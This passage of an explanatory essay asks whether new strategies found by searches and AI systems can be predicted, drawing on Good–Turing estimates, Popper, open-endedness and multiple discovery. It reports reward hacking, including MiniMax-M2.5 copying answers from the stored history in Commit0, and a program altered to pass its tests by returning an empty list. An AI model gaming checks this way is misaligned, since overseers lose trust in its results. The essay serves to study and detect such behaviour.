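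The method can at least put an upper limit on the chance that the next candidate is an exploit. If nobody has found an exploit among 10,000 candidates and every exploit would count as a new kind, that chance is at most about 0.005. But Böhme warns in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) that such limits apply only to faults the checking software can recognise. A tool that detects memory errors may miss an attack that gives a user permissions they should not have. Similarly, if the programmer groups functions by test score, a function that returns stored answers is grouped with other perfect solutions, and the limit doesn't apply to it.

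A kind can be too rare to judge even after it has appeared. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to conditions that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a required number of times. In the running example, a reviewer who wants at least two instances of a strategy before judging it should expect (50 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 0.9%, of further candidates to belong to kinds that have appeared at most once so far.

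### Finding unexpected kinds in what agents have done

People have to notice an unexpected strategy among thousands of ordinary actions before they can judge it. In April 2026, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan presented *Hodoscope*, a tool that searches for unusual behaviour without a list of what to look for. It compares the records of different models. If only one model exploits a loophole, its records will contain actions that the others' records lack.

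The tool splits each agent's record into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model describes each action in two short lines, leaving out details of the particular project, so that similar actions in different projects get similar descriptions. The tool then places the descriptions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. At each point it calculates

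difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A person looks at the areas with the largest differences and decides whether the actions there are a problem.

This exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's stored history still contained the original code. On the map, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinct cluster of actions in which it read this history, and a closer look showed it was copying the answers. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

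An automatic judge might not have caught this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it classified reading the history as a routine step, and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. Examples found with the tool helped two older models detect reward hacking but made one stronger model worse at it, possibly because it focused too much on the hacks in the examples.

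Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading actions at random. These figures assume the reviewer is already looking at the group with the problem. A reviewer who doesn't know which of ten models is cheating would have to check several.

Zhong and colleagues note that the tool works less well if every group misbehaves equally, since the comparison shows little difference. It may also miss behaviour that occurs in only one or two runs, because a few actions don't form a visible cluster. Good–Turing counts these rare kinds, so a team could have good evidence that more surprises are coming and still overlook the rare ones already in its records.

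## Can the content of a new strategy be predicted?

Statistical estimates can forecast that a search will find 35 new kinds of solution, but not what any of them will be. A programmer who wants to block a harmful strategy before it appears needs to know what it will be. Several writers have argued that nobody can know this in advance, at least not in detail. But some prediction must be possible, because people have sometimes foreseen the general kind of discovery a search would make, and separate searchers have sometimes made the same discovery.

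### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked "historicism", his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lays out his argument in five steps. The first three are the main ones. They say that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, and that therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

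Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because people can't know today what they will only know tomorrow. If a chemist in 1920 could have said which mould kills bacteria and how to extract the substance responsible, people would already have known about penicillin in 1920. Similarly, anyone who can describe a new sorting function in enough detail to run it already has the function.

Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he believed he had given one elsewhere. Its conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper includes calculating machines among these predictors in a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* If a search program could work out in the morning which candidate would be its best that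 night, it would already have finished the search. Someone else with a faster computer could run the same search first and announce the result, but that computer would have found the strategy rather than only predicted it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet. A teacher can truthfully tell students that they don't know the answers to the questions they can't answer, but this doesn't show that there are any such questions. The article accepts that the past is full of knowledge nobody anticipated and that the future probably will be too. But this conclusion comes from experience, so a programmer can't determine by logic alone whether a particular search will produce any more surprises.

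### What Popper's argument leaves open

The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but someone can know its rough kind without knowing its content. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build one. In mathematics, people often know exactly what a theorem will state long before they have a proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the spacing of prime numbers in 1859, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved it 167 years later, on November 20, 2026.

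Popper's argument also doesn't rule out knowing when a discovery will be made, although experts often judge dates badly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerned how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not been sure he would live to see it solved. Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that such expectations now need revising.

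The order of discoveries can also surprise people. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove this without also proving the full hypothesis.

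Popper accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses, because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. He thought human history was neither isolated nor repetitive. Best-of-N sampling from a fixed model on a fixed task is much closer to the solar system, since every batch repeats the same process under the same conditions. A search that learns as it goes is more like history, because the process changes along the way.

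A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read about the weaknesses Marx described and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Similarly, a team that correctly predicts an exploit will usually block it. The exploits that occur are therefore mostly ones nobody predicted, which makes designers look worse at forecasting than they are.

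### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, proposed a story about a person with greatly increased intelligence. His editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people's models of the future will stop working once minds smarter than theirs drive events.

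The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built on this idea in two 2008 essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose an amateur plays chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If the amateur could always predict Kasparov's next move, they could play at least as well as he does by making those moves themselves. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move of a stronger one, but the amateur can still be almost certain that Kasparov will win.

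The amateur's uncertainty about Kasparov also differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose the amateur assigns well-calibrated probabilities to Kasparov's possible moves, so that moves rated at 20% occur 20% of the time. If a machine picks moves at random using the same probabilities, the amateur is just as uncertain about each of its moves. But the machine will play far worse than Kasparov, because it will sometimes make the blunders that the amateur couldn't rule out. The amateur can therefore infer something about how the game will end from Kasparov's strength that can't be inferred from the move probabilities alone.

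This argument rules out only perfect prediction. The network that AlphaGo used to suggest moves correctly predicted a human expert's next move 57% of the time. At that rate, if each prediction were independent, it would get ten in a row right about 0.4% of the time. Prediction is easier when the best move is obvious. If Kasparov can give checkmate in one move, any competent player can predict that he will, and Kasparov's skill makes that prediction more reliable.

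For a search, predicting a high score is the equivalent of predicting a win. The team that ran GenProg on the faulty sorting program could reasonably have expected it to find a version that passed the tests. That prediction would have been correct whether GenProg repaired the program or, as happened, made it return an empty list. Designers who are confident in a powerful search can therefore predict that the result will score well on whatever the selector measures, but that confidence gives them no basis for predicting whether they will like the result.

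### Novelty depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, gave a formal definition of endless novelty in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or programs, and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

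- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is an even later item T′ that is harder to predict, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any T, seeing more of the earlier items makes it easier to predict, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) for some t′ between t and T.

The second condition excludes pure noise, which stays unpredictable no matter how long someone watches it. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs. An engineering student finds them new and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien that knows far more about aircraft than the student might understand every design and find none of them new.

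L can be low from the start for a better-informed observer, so the same output is not novel to them. The programmer who had never met an obscure sorting method would be surprised by it, while a colleague who knew the old textbook might have predicted it. A claim that a strategy was unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who was predicting and what they already knew.

Under the definition, an open-ended system must eventually produce things that are harder for any given observer to predict, but its next few products may be easy to predict. No finite record can show that a real system will keep producing harder-to-predict things forever.

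### Discoveries that several people made independently

In the 1840s, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently concluded that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle then found Neptune there. Each man could in principle have forecast the other's result, because they had the same theory and observations.

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people usually make a scientific discovery independently, and that a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. Many apparent exceptions would have had several discoverers, but scientists often abandon their work when they learn that a rival has published first. They also hurry to publish because they expect others to make the same discovery soon. If Merton was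 right, the state of a field largely determines what people will discover next, and someone who knew the field well could often predict it.

He and Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples. Two people had independently made the discovery in 179 cases, three people in 51, four in 17, and five or more in another 17. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making any given discovery, and that the average number who make it is μ. The probability that exactly k people make it is then given by the Poisson distribution,

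P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With 1,000 possible discoveries and μ = 1, the formula predicts that 184 will have two discoverers, 61 will have three, 15 will have four, and 4 will have five or more.

Simonton developed this into a reply to Merton in the late 1970s. The same formula predicts that 368 of the discoveries will have exactly one discoverer each and another 368 will have none. Multiples can therefore be common even if no discovery is inevitable, and single discoveries would outnumber them. Simonton also argued that many multiples match only in general terms. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but with different notation and basic concepts.

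The fit with the Poisson distribution is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody can count the discoveries that people failed to make, and historians probably notice famous multiples more than obscure ones. The formula also predicts only 4 discoveries with five or more discoverers, against 17 in Merton's list. This excess suggests that some discoveries were much more likely than average, and an informed observer would have had the best chance of predicting those. Simonton's point about Newton and Leibniz suggests that even then the observer might have predicted the kind of discovery but not its details.

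### Two strategies that machines found again

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself without studying any human games. Over thousands of years, human players have developed standard sequences called joseki for playing in the corners of the board. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero discovered all of these sequences during its 40 days of training. It later replaced some of them with new ones that human players didn't know, and top players now study and use these.

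The other case involves the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two average scores. An extortionate player can, for instance, guarantee that

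own average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

One way to achieve this is to choose each move at random, with a probability of cooperating that depends on the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extortionate player cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortionate player defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

An opponent who always defects against the extortionate player averages 1 point. One who always cooperates averages 1.91, the most anyone can get against this strategy, while the extortionate player averages 3.73. An opponent who is only learning to improve its own score will therefore learn to cooperate with a player who exploits it.

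M-FOS, a small learning system from 2022, discovered extortion strategies of this type by itself, with no prior knowledge of them. Its designers wanted agents that could influence how an opponent learns without being given a model of how the opponent works, and they were surprised when extortion appeared. Dharna and colleagues observe that M-FOS would have discovered these strategies first if theorists had been only a little slower.

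Someone who knew the literature could have listed extortion and the human joseki as likely results before either system was trained. But nobody could have listed extortion in 2011, before Press and Dyson published their work, or used human knowledge to list AlphaGo Zero's new joseki. Both games are also favourable cases for prediction, since they have fixed rules and an exact score, and people had studied them for a long time. An observer can recognise a rediscovery only if people already know the strategy, so the two cases can't show what share of a machine's strategies humans could have predicted.

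### A score for what an agent will neglect

Knowing which quality an agent will neglect would help designers even if they couldn't predict how the agent will neglect it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a "distortion index" that designers can calculate before releasing a system. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

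In the model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and brevity. Quality i has a true importance wᵢ to the designers. If the reward measures it, it also has a reward weight rᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives the agent, as opposed to the designers' real aims. The index is

Dᵢ = λ(rᵢ/wᵢ) + (1 − λ) for a quality that the reward measures,

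Dᵢ = 1 − λ for a quality that it does not.

Designers can estimate r by calculating how the reward model's score changes when a quality changes slightly. They have to estimate w by asking experts or users.

Suppose a chatbot's designers care equally about accuracy, pleasantness and brevity, so each w is 1. The reward model's weights are 1.2 for accuracy, 5 for pleasantness and 0 for brevity. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality rise with the square root of the effort put into it.

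| Quality | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Agent's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.1 | 33% | 12% |
| Pleasantness | 3.0 | 33% | 86% |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 33% | 2% |

Wang and Huang prove that, within the model, an agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into a quality the reward doesn't measure, and brevity in the example is consistent with this. They also state that if extra effort improves every quality in the same way, an agent will put too much effort into any measured quality with an index above 1. The example meets that condition and accuracy has an index of 1.1, but accuracy gets almost two-thirds less effort than is ideal. The claim fails because effort is limited, so effort can go to a quality with a much higher index instead.

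They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools can interact, T tools create at least T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, which is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. A team that can run five checks per tool would cover about 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. They therefore predict that giving the same model more tools will make it worse on qualities that nobody measures.

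They tested none of these predictions and list such tests as future work. Their examples, such as chatbots that flatter users or write at unnecessary length, are behaviours researchers already knew about. The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues fits the general pattern, since a rubric that mostly rewarded including things produced more complete but less accurate answers. But nobody calculated an index for that rubric beforehand.

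Even if the index works, someone has to list the qualities first. For the key-value store that stored nothing, a designer could have used the index to see that the agent might neglect to store users' values, but only after listing this as a quality. A designer who had thought of it could have added a test instead. The index also gives every unmeasured quality the same value, and it doesn't describe the exploit, which was to generate the predictable test values on request.

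### Whether AI would mostly find counterexamples

By August 2026, AI had solved enough open problems in mathematics for people to predict what kind of result it would produce. One idea was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general claim. This was plausible because a search can generate many objects and test each one. Gowers noted that AI systems had used counterexamples to solve almost all of their most famous problems, including the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, although they could also find difficult proofs.

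He warned that "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is some number N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. This disproves the claim that for every N, some larger odd number is not the sum of three primes, so one could say that Vinogradov found a counterexample to that claim. No mathematician would describe it that way, because the hard part was dealing with all the large numbers, and choosing N was an afterthought. Classifying a result therefore requires judging which part of the problem was interesting.

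Leech and colleagues later examined a much larger set of problems, the 372 open problems covered by OpenAI's October 2026 release. They found that 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples and that most were general proofs, so a forecast that AI would mainly find counterexamples would have been wrong for this release.

The count doesn't show that Gowers was wrong about the famous results up to August. AI systems may have improved at proofs since then, or a counterexample to a well-known conjecture may attract more attention than a long proof. The figure also comes from a single company's release, and a looser definition of "counterexample" could raise it. Nor does the count show whether AI finds counterexamples more often than mathematicians do, which would require counting human results under the same definition.
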